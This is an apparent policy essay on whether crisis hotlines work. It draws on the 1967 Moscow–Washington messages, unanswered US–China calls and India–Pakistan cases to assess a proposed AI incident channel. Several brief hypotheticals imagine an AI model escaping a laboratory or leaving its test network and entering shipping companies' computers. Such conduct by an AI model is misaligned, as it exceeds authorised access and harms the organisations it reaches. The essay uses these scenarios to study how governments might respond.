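Nobody seems to have run a wargame that compares crises with and without a hotline. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, knew of no such experiment when it published its hotline study, *Call me, maybe?*, although it estimated that one game would cost only $25,000 to $50,000. The evidence is therefore historical, and most of it comes from the Six-Day War in June 1967.

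### Why the line carried text

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter in which Nikita Khrushchev offered a settlement. A second, tougher letter arrived before the Americans had drafted a reply. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2024) describes Kennedy's advisers struggling with the contradiction between the two. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams home by Western Union messenger. At one point Khrushchev answered Kennedy over Radio Moscow because it was faster.

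Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested a direct link in 1958, but negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). The original proposal was for a telephone, but the negotiators chose a teletype because a leader on the phone might lose his temper or phrase something badly, and an interpreter might make it worse. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated. The line opened on 30 August 1963.

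The Moscow–Washington hotline was quick enough during the Six-Day War. On 10 June 1967, a Soviet message took four minutes to reach the American terminal, and President Johnson had a translation thirteen minutes later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. But putting messages in writing did not prevent every misunderstanding. In the Office of the Historian's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, recalled that American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Premier Alexei Kosygin and were told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first message used that form of address, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them.

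### The known uses

Simon and Simon count eleven known episodes in which either side used the Moscow–Washington line during the Cold War. Sources differ about which use came first. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* begins with Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but the State Department Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note* calls a Soviet message of 5 June 1967 the first substantive one.

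Lists of the Moscow–Washington hotline's uses after 1967 usually include the India–Pakistan war of 1971, the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 (listed in Space War's *Moscow calling*), and several uses under Reagan. Some lists continue to the Gulf War and the attacks of September 2001. A State Department text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* says the link "has proved its worth" and cites 1967 and 1973. But these lists show only that someone sent a message, not that it worked. The 1979 message, for example, did not get the Soviet army to leave Afghanistan.

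One reported use of the Moscow–Washington hotline closely resembles the notification that people now want for AI. On 28 December 1984, the Soviet Union reportedly used it to warn Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg but came down in Finland. This would be an excellent example if it were well sourced, but the account appears to go back to a British tabloid.

Leaders now have other ways to talk. According to Electrospaces, a website about government communications, phone and video calls between the American and Russian presidents, such as Biden's call to Putin just before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, don't run over the hotline.

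### Counting the messages of 1967

The Six-Day War began on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt, and soon drew in Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed the Arab states and the United States backed Israel, so each superpower had reason to fear that the other would intervene.

Founders Pledge classed 85.7 percent of the hotline messages as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 percent as mixed or unclear. Those percentages correspond to 18, 1 and 2 messages out of 21. The State Department's historians count 20 messages, and Simon and Simon count 19 plus a telegram from the Secretary of State that the Americans sent again over the line. The difference between these counts hardly matters, but with so few messages, reclassifying one changes a category's share by almost five percentage points.

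Some of these uses probably need reclassifying. The first Soviet message expressed a general wish for peace and hinted that Washington should restrain Israel, but Simon and Simon doubt that this was its real purpose. It contained nothing that couldn't have waited a few hours, and it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan were already fighting. Before the war, Kosygin had inspected the machine and remarked that it might soon be needed. Simon and Simon suspect that the Politburo drafted the message in advance, possibly to win time for the Arab armies. They can't prove this, but it points to a weakness in the coding, which can't distinguish a message meant to buy time from crisis management. This is the cheap talk problem again.

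A count also gives every message the same weight, and the one threat mattered more than most of the others combined.

### Two messages about American aircraft

The best evidence that a hotline message changed anything is the Soviet response to Johnson's denial of a false rumor. On 6 June Cairo alleged that planes from American carriers had joined the attack on Egypt, and the Soviet press was also accusing the United States of taking part. In *175. Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson called the Egyptian charge an invention and added that Kosygin knew where the carriers were. Kosygin knew or could easily find out, because Soviet ships had been shadowing them for four days. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow questioned the ships' crews, who confirmed the American account, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. American diplomats had already made the same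 complaint through ordinary channels with little effect.

The receiver could check this message with its own ships, so it didn't have to trust the sender. But the benefit was limited, because Kosygin never told Johnson the result of the inquiry, and American diplomats kept disputing an accusation that Moscow had quietly dropped.

Two days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that planes from the carrier *Saratoga* were flying to the scene solely to investigate. Kosygin replied about an hour later that he had passed this on to President Nasser of Egypt. Thompson thought this exchange was a very successful use of the line, and it is the standard example of a hotline working as intended.

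Military telegrams reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that the fleet's commander sent armed planes to defend the ship, with authority to destroy the attackers if necessary, then ordered them back at 10:40 a.m. Washington time. Johnson's message went out at 11:17, so it described a flight that the commander had already recalled, and in milder terms than the original orders. The White House was probably working from outdated information rather than lying. But a Soviet officer who had intercepted the first order could reasonably have concluded that Washington was using the hotline to deceive him.

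A State Department official had also telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires with the same news at 10:15, an hour before Johnson's message. The hotline may still have got the news to Kosygin sooner, since the chargé had to report to Moscow, but nobody knows whether the time saved mattered.

### The Soviet threat of 10 June

By Saturday 10 June Israel had beaten Egypt and Jordan and was advancing into Syria, the ally Moscow cared about most. The documents give the sequence almost to the minute:

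| Washington time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 a.m. | Israel answers an urgent American message of the previous night: it intends to stop firing within hours |
| 7:45 | The US ambassador in Tel Aviv reports that Israel believes the firing has stopped |
| 8:48 | Kosygin writes that unless Israel stops within hours, the Soviet Union will take action, "including military" |
| 9:39 | Johnson replies with Israel's assurances and asks Moscow to press Syria |
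| 9:44 | Kosygin writes that the assurances are wrong and Israel is advancing on Damascus |
| About 10:00 | A senior US official tells the Israeli ambassador that the fighting has to stop |
| 10:58 | Johnson writes that Israel denies any advance on Damascus and has accepted UN arrangements for a ceasefire |
| 11:31 | Kosygin writes that he has contacted Damascus, and that fighting continues near Kuneitra |
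| 11:58 | Johnson writes that the fighting seems to be ending |

The threat clearly had an effect in Washington. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained the word "military". *244. Memorandum for the Record*, written by the White House aide Saunders, records what CIA director Richard Helms remembered of the meeting. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left early to press the Israeli ambassador. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara proposed turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course at once, and Johnson agreed to the move.

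None of Johnson's three messages that morning mentioned the fleet. He kept his words calm and used the ships as the warning, the sort of costly signal that Fearon thought governments need. Moving the ships also carried the risk that Fearon saw in such signals, because it brought two navies closer together.

It is harder to show that the exchange changed what Israel did. American pressure had begun the night before, and by 9:39 Johnson could already tell Kosygin that Israel was arranging a ceasefire with the UN's representative, General Odd Bull. The American ambassador in Tel Aviv reported that evening that Israel had decided before his new instructions arrived. But he also listed "clear signal of US anxieties" among Israel's reasons, and Israel's own ambassador had by then reported a talk in which Katzenbach said that Washington had passed Israel's assurances on to the Russians and would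 lose credibility if they were false. So the hotline may have given the Americans one more reason to hold Israel to its word, though I think this had only a small effect because Israel had mostly decided already.

Whether the hotline helped depends on what the Soviets had decided, which remains unknown. If the Politburo was about to intervene, Johnson's quick, factual replies may have prevented a war between the superpowers. If it was bluffing, the line gave it a fast way to frighten the White House. Moscow could also have made the threat without a hotline. It had broken off relations with Israel that morning, and a Soviet diplomat in New York gave an American colleague a similar warning the same day. Founders Pledge notes that historians have read this exchange in opposite ways. Ball (1991), in *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington*, thought it might have prevented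 a confrontation, while Miller thought the hotline had "intensified the crisis". Simon and Simon take a position between the two, calling the threat reckless and crediting the outcome mostly to American restraint.

Simon and Simon also found two problems unrelated to honesty. First, a hotline can move faster than the rest of a government. On 6 June Johnson offered to support a ceasefire and an Israeli withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and meanwhile the Soviet ambassador at the UN, working from late instructions, accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have agreed to include the withdrawal. Second, fast messages leave no time for slower sources of information. On 10 June a KGB officer had orders to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would react if the Soviets intervened, but the hotline exchange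 was over by lunchtime.

### Crises in which nobody called

Neither side used the Moscow–Washington hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 war, while Egypt expelled UN troops and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Simon and Simon think the Soviet Union would have been prudent to use it then.

The Moscow–Washington hotline was apparently unused again in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer. Parts of the Soviet leadership seem to have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, but no hotline message about it is known. Skeptics can fairly count this against the hotline, though each side had a reason not to use it. The Americans had little idea that they were frightening the Soviets, so they had nothing to explain. A Soviet official who believed that an attack was coming would hardly have expected an honest answer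 from the attacker. A hotline helps only after somebody has noticed the misunderstanding and thinks it worth asking the other side.

After their 1971 war, India and Pakistan set up a hotline modeled on the one between Moscow and Washington. It connects the officers who direct each army's operations. In 2004 they agreed on another, meant for incidents that one side could mistake for a nuclear attack. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. Pakistan reportedly prepared to retaliate, and India reportedly did not use the hotline. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later.

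This case is the strongest evidence in the record against an AI incident channel. A machine had malfunctioned, the Indian government knew it, and the equipment and agreement were already in place. India had every reason to want Pakistan to believe the truth, yet it didn't call. Embarrassment or a slow chain of command might explain the silence, and either could also delay a ministry that has just learned that an AI system has escaped from one of its laboratories.

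The best recent case for a hotline also comes from India and Pakistan. After several days of air and missile strikes, they agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May 2025. India's foreign secretary said that Pakistan's director general of military operations had called his Indian counterpart that afternoon and that the two had agreed to stop firing at five o'clock. Each side accused the other of violations within hours, but the ceasefire then largely held.

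The call helped end the war, though it was probably not the reason the war ended. President Trump credited American mediation, which India denied. Once both governments wanted to stop, they still had to agree on a time and get the order to their troops, and the military line suited that job. The call was much more like the promises about future action that worked in Charness's experiments than the after-the-fact explanations that mostly failed. It served what Ball calls war termination, one of three purposes he gives for the Moscow line, along with managing crises and controlling escalation.

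### Why the record settles so little

Neither Washington nor Moscow has published a list of the times it used the hotline. Scholars can readily access only the messages from 1967, and governments choose what to declassify, so the publicly known successes and failures may not be typical. The Soviet evidence is even less reliable. Simon and Simon warn that the Politburo's records left out the details of its discussions and that Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents with future readers in mind.

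Participants praise the hotline, but they aren't neutral. Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had helped to "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon could only partly confirm this claim.

Even with fuller archives, it would be hard to tell whether hotlines help settle crises. Governments that are learning to live with each other tend both to install hotlines and to settle their crises peacefully, so the two can be correlated even if hotlines have no effect. Moscow and Washington signed their hotline agreement just after a crisis that had terrified them both, and agreed on a partial nuclear test ban the same summer. Leaders also tend to use hotlines in the most dangerous moments, which can make hotlines look less effective than they are. With only a dozen or so crises, counting outcomes can't separate these effects.

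### A small chance of preventing a catastrophe

Proponents can accept all of this and still argue that a hotline is worth having if it prevents one large enough disaster.

In an example from Founders Pledge, the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, one nuclear war in five grows from a limited war with a million deaths into a general one with a billion, and a hotline able to survive the first explosions would stop one in a thousand of those escalations. Such a hotline would save about 2,000 lives a year in expectation (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.001 × roughly a billion). At $10 million a year, it would cost $5,000 per life saved, which compares well with very good charities.

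I find this argument persuasive against the complaint that hotlines rarely matter, but its weak point is that the one-in-a-thousand figure is an illustration, not an estimate. If the hotline made escalation more likely by the same amount, the same calculation would give 2,000 extra deaths a year. Founders Pledge admits that it doesn't know whether hotlines raise or lower the risk on balance, and the threat Moscow sent over the hotline on 10 June 1967 is a real reason for doubt. My guess is that hotlines lower the risk, because Moscow could have delivered its threat by other means that morning, but Kosygin had no other way to get an answer from Johnson within the hour. No historical record could confirm an effect of one in a thousand in either direction.

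The example also covers only a narrow case. It compares a hotline that would survive a nuclear war with existing ones that might not, when ordinary communications have failed. Most AI incidents would leave the phones working, so a proponent who borrows the argument has to count only the cases in which the new channel delivers a message that would otherwise have come too late or reached the wrong person.

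### Whether a new line adds anything

Founders Pledge concludes that new hotlines probably add little. The most dangerous pairs of rivals, including the United States and China, already have them. It would rather see money spent on making existing lines sturdier, studying whether they work, and finding out why China often doesn't answer.

This objection applies well to an AI hotline between leaders. Trump and Xi can already reach each other if they both want to, and a second line to the same office would not make either of them more willing to answer. Senator Cantwell's proposal is vulnerable to this objection, at least the part modeled on the Washington–Moscow link.

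The Founders Pledge argument applies less well to notification. Founders Pledge counted pairs of countries, but an AI incident channel of the kind Elmgren and Koh propose would connect civilian officials, backed by engineers, who could tell whether a report of stolen model weights made sense. No existing line between Washington and Beijing connects such people. The study was also written for philanthropists, who have to choose between causes, and a government that already employs the officials faces a much smaller cost.

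Even so, new equipment may not be necessary. In 1971 Washington and Moscow upgraded their existing line and agreed, in the Accidents Measures Agreement, on what each would report. Ruhl would accept a similar arrangement for AI on existing US–China lines. It would be cheaper than a new channel and would address what counts as an incident, which the September 2026 texts leave open. However, India and Pakistan also had an agreement about dangerous accidents, and no one called in 2022.

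## Why American crisis calls to China have often gone unanswered

Unlike India, which never called Pakistan in 2022, Washington did try to reach Beijing in the cases that American officials complain about, but Beijing answered late or not at all. Critics of an AI hotline rely heavily on these cases, though most did not clearly involve a hotline.

The United States and China have two main crisis lines, one between their leaders and one between their defense ministries. In October 1997, Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up the leaders' line, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998. This is probably why Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, dates the line to 1997 and RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, dates it to 1998. The defense ministries' line, the Defense Telephone Link, followed in 2008, and the governments added video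 calls in 2015.

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, list five crises in which communication failed. Memoirs and official records fill in some of the details:

| Crisis | Who tried to reach whom | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang | Request for a phone call | They spoke about five days later |
| Hainan collision, April 2001 | US ambassador to the Foreign Ministry | Ordinary telephone | The ministry called back after about 12 hours |
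| Underwater drone, December 2016 | US Navy to a Chinese ship | Radio | The ship acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | US defense secretary and top general to their counterparts | Unclear | No contact |
| Balloon, February 2023 | US defense secretary to the Chinese defense minister | Defense Telephone Link | The minister declined |

Beijing clearly refused a call on a crisis line only in the balloon case. The list is better evidence that it is slow to talk in a crisis on any channel.

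### Belgrade and Hainan

American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at 5:45 a.m. Beijing time on 8 May 1999, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government*, and killed three journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake. Wu (2008), a Fudan University scholar, writes in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States* that Clinton tried to talk to Jiang over the hotline on 9 May, but the Chinese side "initially declined to arrange the call".

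The American government described this a little differently at the time. On 10 May the White House press secretary said that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message offering to talk by phone when Jiang was ready, and that "the ball would be in his court". Two days later a reporter asked whether Jiang had signaled that he was ready, and the press secretary replied, "The phone has not rung." He added that the hotline was open, but that the two presidents usually sent notes instead of calling.

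The Chinese ambassador told the White House on 13 May that Jiang would talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis 'Crucial Test'*, and the two men spoke on the night of 14 May, Beijing time. Jiang made Clinton wait, but nobody has shown that calls on a hotline went unanswered. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) adds that Jiang told Clinton he had received his letter, so a written apology had reached Jiang before he would take a call.

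On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan Island with 24 people on board. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, told The Wire China (2026) that the Chinese Foreign Ministry took no calls from his embassy until about nine that night, when it urgently asked to see him. In *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident between China and the United States*, Tang (2009), the foreign minister at the time, puts the collision at 9:07 in the morning, which makes the delay about twelve hours. Pacific Forum's figure of 24 hours is probably too high.

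Accounts also disagree about the channel. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, says that China didn't engage its "military hotline", but the defense link wasn't set up until seven years later. The leaders' line existed, but Pacific Forum says that nobody used it, including the Americans. According to Wu, President Bush did nothing at first because he expected China to release the crew within a day. Wu thinks things would have gone quite differently if Bush had then contacted Jiang privately instead of making a harsh public statement.

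The twelve-hour delay seems to have had fairly ordinary causes. Wu writes that it was a Sunday, that China's leaders were out of Beijing planting trees, and that officials needed time to collect the facts and agree on a position. Admiral Dennis Blair, who headed the US Pacific Command, learned more at a seminar in Beijing several years later. He told The Wire China that Hainan had sent up five reports of the collision, all different. Chinese participants confirmed that their side hadn't figured out what to do.

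The silence hurt China too. Six hours after the collision, while China's Foreign Ministry was still not taking calls, US Pacific Command announced the collision on its website and asked for the plane and crew back. Tang complains that the statement did not mention the Chinese pilot. Wu thinks the announcement ruled out resolving the incident through quiet diplomacy.

### From the *Impeccable* to the balloon

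Freeman and McFarland leave out a March 2009 case that counts as a failure or a success depending on who describes it. Chinese vessels had surrounded an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former adviser to the US Navy's chief recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials from the two militaries spoke roughly 24 hours later. But Haenle (2021), who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, cites the case as a success in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, and says that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. Both accounts can be true. Haenle adds that successes of this kind stay out of the headlines, so a list of famous crises will make the lines look worse than they are.

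David Sedney, who negotiated the Defense Telephone Link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up when the Americans ran a test or called with holiday greetings. If the subject was at all sensitive, he said, they would say they had to check with their leaders and call back, and then nothing happened.

The drone case is weak evidence about hotlines, because the Americans apparently never tried the defense link. When House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could reach his Chinese counterpart. The silence was part of a wider policy. Zhang (2024), of a Beijing research institute, writes in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management* that the visit led to "the suspension of all communication".

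In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defense minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's Defense Ministry said publicly that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. By then Austin was offering to explain something he could no longer change. Explanations after the fact also did poorly in Charness's experiments.

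### The call that got through in 2020

In the autumn of 2020 Beijing misread a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). Freeman and McFarland say Beijing feared an "October surprise", a crisis that President Trump would manufacture before the election. Milley reached his Chinese counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link and assured him that nothing of the kind was coming. Crisis Group thinks messages through defense channels helped ease the tension.

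The Americans knew they had something to explain partly because of Track 2 dialogue, the unofficial talks between experts and retired officials. Freeman and McFarland say such contacts had passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. No such contacts relayed concerns during Able Archer in 1983. The indirect route also suggests that Beijing did not call the Americans itself, even though it feared an attack.

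Milley gave up nothing by offering his assurance, and his counterpart couldn't check it, so under the simple cheap talk model it should have had no effect. It may have worked because Beijing badly wanted an answer and had some history with Milley, though Beijing could also see, week by week, that no attack came.

The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when no hotline existed, fits the same pattern. Wu writes that China announced the dates and locations of its missile tests and exercises beforehand and privately told Washington how far they would extend. The Americans let Beijing know that their aircraft carriers would stay out of the strait. In the interview *China* (Zhao and Mishra 2024), the Carnegie scholar Tong Zhao says that China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral communication when it is really worried about escalation.

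The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* goes further and concludes that the silence is deliberate, not the result of incompetence, and that an unanswered call means Chinese leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. That may be right about the balloon, but Blair and Wu report that in 2001 the ministry was silent because nobody had decided what to say. An American official who assumed that every silence meant calm would eventually make a serious mistake.

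### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Freeman and McFarland say China is slow to answer because nobody in its system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A junior official who talked to a foreign government on his own would risk accusations of foreign influence. Zhao says that a message on a defense line also reportedly goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, which then decides which military body should get it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, a former US official says that people in this system mainly want to avoid blame, so nobody volunteers to report bad news to superiors.

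China can also delay answering as a tactic. Freeman and McFarland find that Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage. Wang Xue of Nanjing University says, in the Jamestown Foundation's translation, that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure to prevent accidental escalation". The 1999 case suggests that delay can win concessions. On 10 May the Foreign Ministry demanded an official apology, a full investigation, its results, and punishment for those responsible. By the time Jiang took the call, Clinton had apologized in public and signed a book of condolence at the White House. On the phone, he promised the investigation.

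Hu Bo, who directs a maritime strategy center at Peking University, writes that crisis management between great powers has purposes besides preventing incidents, including "limiting the adversary at the lowest cost". He also thinks China can't be as open as the United States, because the two are not military equals as Washington and Moscow were. Uncertainty is useful to the weaker side. Haenle heard a version of this argument in 2021 from Chinese experts, some of whom thought that contacts that reduce uncertainty work against the military's efforts at deterrence.

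Another objection is that hotlines don't address the causes of crises. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the Chinese military's National Defense University, write that such measures cannot address "the deeper or more fundamental contradictions between both sides". Tang, for example, writes in his memoir that the 2001 collision only seemed accidental, since American surveillance flights had been growing more frequent and coming closer to the coast for months while Washington ignored China's protests. Similarly, Defense Ministry spokesman Tan Kefei said in 2021 that Washington shouldn't claim to want a hotline while it keeps building up its forces in the region.

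These writers don't all oppose hotlines. Hu Bo would like one between regional commanders. Wu criticizes his own country's Foreign Ministry for its slow response in 2001, and Zhang's *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025) calls for sustained joint efforts by both governments. They disagree with the Americans mostly about what a hotline is for and whether answering it concedes something.

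### Would a working line make either side bolder?

The most interesting Chinese objection, the one in Freeman and McFarland's title, is that hotlines are seatbelts for speeders, which let the Americans drive faster. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when protected from some of its consequences. Zhao, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese leaders fear that effective hotlines could encourage close-range American surveillance. If they are right, refusing calls makes sense, because an unanswered hotline offers no protection.

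By the second half of 2000, American planes were flying four or five surveillance missions a week about fifty miles off the Chinese coast. Wu attributes this to the end of NATO's operations in Kosovo, which had freed planes in Europe. This is a simpler explanation than the leaders' line, though the timing may seem to fit that too, since the two governments had set up the line in 1998.

What happened after the collision fits the moral hazard argument less well. The Americans had just learned that Beijing might not answer for twelve hours, which should have made them more cautious. Blair says that they stopped the flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighters close by, partly so as not to be "run off the range". American surveillance evidently didn't depend on confidence that Beijing would answer a call. Blair also says that Chinese pilots flew with much more discipline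 afterwards. He isn't a neutral witness, but if he is right, the collision made the Chinese side more careful, which is at least the kind of effect the argument assumes.

Better evidence is possible. The most direct would be a planning document in which a commander approves a closer approach because a hotline could contain any accident. Researchers could also count flights and dangerous interceptions during the months when Beijing had cut off military contacts, as it did after Pelosi's visit. If the line emboldens either side, that side's pilots should keep farther away when it is down. But Beijing cuts contacts when it thinks the Americans are being bold, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mislead. Comparing the changes with American flights near another country whose lines stayed open would help. None of the writers above offers such a comparison.

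American flights would have to increase a great deal before a hotline made fighting more likely. Suppose there are 200 flights a year, one in a thousand ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. That is one fight every fifty years on average. If a working hotline halves the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the Americans would have to make more than 400 flights a year before the risk of fighting rose. A hotline is unlikely to double the number of flights.

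Beijing, however, objects to the flights themselves. If the hotline led to 300 flights a year, the danger of fighting would still fall by a quarter, but China would face 100 more flights and 50% more collisions. A Chinese analyst might call that a defeat, even though an American analyst would call it a success. The moral hazard argument is therefore a good explanation of why Beijing might not answer, but weak support for the claim that hotlines make war more likely.

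### How far this applies to AI accidents

Most of these explanations concern American forces near China. The moral hazard and bargaining explanations would be much weaker if criminals stole a powerful AI model and used it against companies in both countries. Beijing would have no American operation to legitimize by answering, and delay would give it little leverage while its own networks were under attack. Both explanations still apply fully to military systems. In Ruhl's scenario of the stray American vehicle, Chinese officials could easily think that a hotline for explaining such mishaps makes it easier for the United States to send the vehicles.

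Whether Beijing believes an incident was an accident also matters. In 1999, Chinese leaders thought the U.S. bombing of their Belgrade embassy was deliberate, and Clinton waited about five days for a response. In 2001, Wu reports, they concluded from the first reports that the collision was an accident. The U.S. embassy in Beijing still waited twelve hours for a response, and China held the crew for eleven days while the two governments argued over an apology. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that China responds sooner when both sides agree that an incident was an accident, even if they still dispute who is to blame.

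The bureaucratic explanation applies even more strongly to AI. Five offices or officials on Hainan could not agree on what had happened between two airplanes. An AI failure would be harder to describe, and the people who understood it might work for a company rather than a ministry. Before anyone could decide what to say, a duty officer would have to explain the failure to superiors who had never seen anything like it. If the software were spreading, a twelve-hour delay would also let it spread further.

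The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on years of simulations with Chinese participants, warns that American leaders may misread delays in China's replies. After a suspicious cyberattack, an American president could easily take twelve hours of silence as a sign of guilt. An unanswered hotline could then be worse than no hotline, because without one there would be no unanswered call to misinterpret.

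The same reluctance to pass on bad news would also affect messages from China. Nearly all the cases above concern Americans trying to reach Chinese officials, but a notification scheme also needs Chinese officials to report their own accidents, which they might not do even if they answered every American call. If a laboratory in Shanghai lost control of a model, it would have to tell its superiors, and they would have to tell theirs, before anyone could tell Washington.

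Two of the political explanations also apply to AI. Where Chinese developers are behind their American rivals, they have the weaker side's reason for secrecy. For Beijing, the American export controls on AI chips are also an obvious candidate for a root cause, and Washington kept them out of its September proposal. New controls in the week of an AI incident might be enough to spoil "the proper atmosphere".

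### Changing the design of the line

Freeman and McFarland take up two suggestions from Ruhl, one of which is to use text. An official who isn't allowed to talk to a foreigner in real time can still receive a written message and pass it upward, and the leaders can read it before deciding whether to reply. Clinton's letter is decent evidence for this, since it reached Jiang when a phone call could not. For notification, that may be all the sender needs, because a warning that someone has stolen a model is useful to the receiver whether or not he replies.

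Ruhl also suggests a way to acknowledge a message without formally answering it. A junior officer could confirm that it had arrived without committing the government to anything. Wu made a similar suggestion from the Chinese side in 2008, writing that the ministry could have met Prueher earlier just to tell him how the crew was, and left the official response for later. An acknowledgment would also make silence easier to interpret, because the caller would know that somebody had the message. But an acknowledgment is only a start. The Chinese ship in 2016 acknowledged the American radio messages and kept the drone, at least for the moment, and Sedney's "we'll check" was a kind of acknowledgment too. It would help to agree on when the next message is due, even if it says only that officials are still investigating.

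Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian hosts has weaker support in this record. They are right that military contacts suffer quickly, since Beijing postponed high-level military exchanges within two days of the 1999 bombing. But it suspended the dialogue on human rights at the same time, and the Foreign Ministry, one of the two Chinese agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggest, took no calls in 2001. Civilian officials who need the leaders' permission to speak are as slow as generals who need it. The case for civilian hosts is better when they are also specialists. Zhao describes a space line on which American operators can warn their Chinese counterparts of satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry or the embassies. Although the line is military, it carries the sort of narrow technical message that an AI notification would be.

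The 48-hour rule on the Defense Telephone Link is less of an obstacle than it sounds. According to Fortune, the 2008 agreement gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call, but nothing in it prevents officials from talking immediately. Dropping the rule would not have changed Wei's mind in 2023. It might still be worth dropping for AI, since officials could no longer cite the agreement to justify a delay. The Jamestown Foundation found only one set of Chinese hotlines without such a response window, which connects brigade and battalion commanders on the disputed border with India. Those officers know the ground and can deal with a minor clash as it happens.

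The border lines suggest a remedy that addresses the cause of the delays more directly. If Chinese officials can't speak until the leadership has decided, the leadership could authorize a duty officer in advance to confirm receipt of any message, say whether a named system is Chinese, and report that engineers are trying to shut it down. Even saying whether a system is Chinese might be too much for a military that values secrecy, and leaders could always withdraw the permission in a confrontation.

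## Intelligence given away and false reassurance in past notifications

A duty officer in Beijing who confirmed that a runaway AI system was Chinese would be giving Washington intelligence. American officers would have the same problem with American accidents. Suppose Washington sent Beijing this message:

> An unreleased American model left its test network at 02:10 and entered the computers of three shipping companies. Engineers noticed at 09:40 and cut off its access at 11:00. They are still looking for copies.

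| Part of the message | What the receiver can infer |
|---|---|
| The model left its test network | An American company has a model that can do this, and its test network has a hole |
| It entered three shipping companies | Their defenses fail against this kind of attack |
| Engineers noticed at 09:40 | An intruder may have seven and a half hours before anyone notices |
| They cut off access at 11:00 | The company took 80 minutes to respond |
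| They are still looking for copies | The company can't keep track of its own model |

Asking a question can also reveal intelligence. If Beijing asked whether a program in its port computers was American, it would reveal that it had found the program in those computers and didn't know whose it was. A government could also ask about an invented incident to find out how much the other side knew.

### Theft of American technology

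In May 2026, as the Trump administration planned AI talks with China, Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as seeing "the likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft". He was talking about the dialogue in general and did not explain how the theft would happen. A meeting where engineers compare their testing methods offers many more chances for theft than a text message about an accident, so his warning applies mainly to routine exchange. Two other senators were more open to talks. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted to see the details first, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported the administration.

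Many in Congress shared Blumenthal's worry that spring. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill to punish foreigners who extract key features of American AI models, according to PBS. But if foreigners are already doing this, as the accusations hold, a hotline seems to add little to the problem. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American AI companies were already vulnerable to hacking and to insiders, and that Chinese engineers also innovate themselves. A rival with those options would learn little from an incident report about how to build a model. It might still learn which failures the Americans had noticed, which is security information that is hard to steal.

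### Where China's reports of software flaws go

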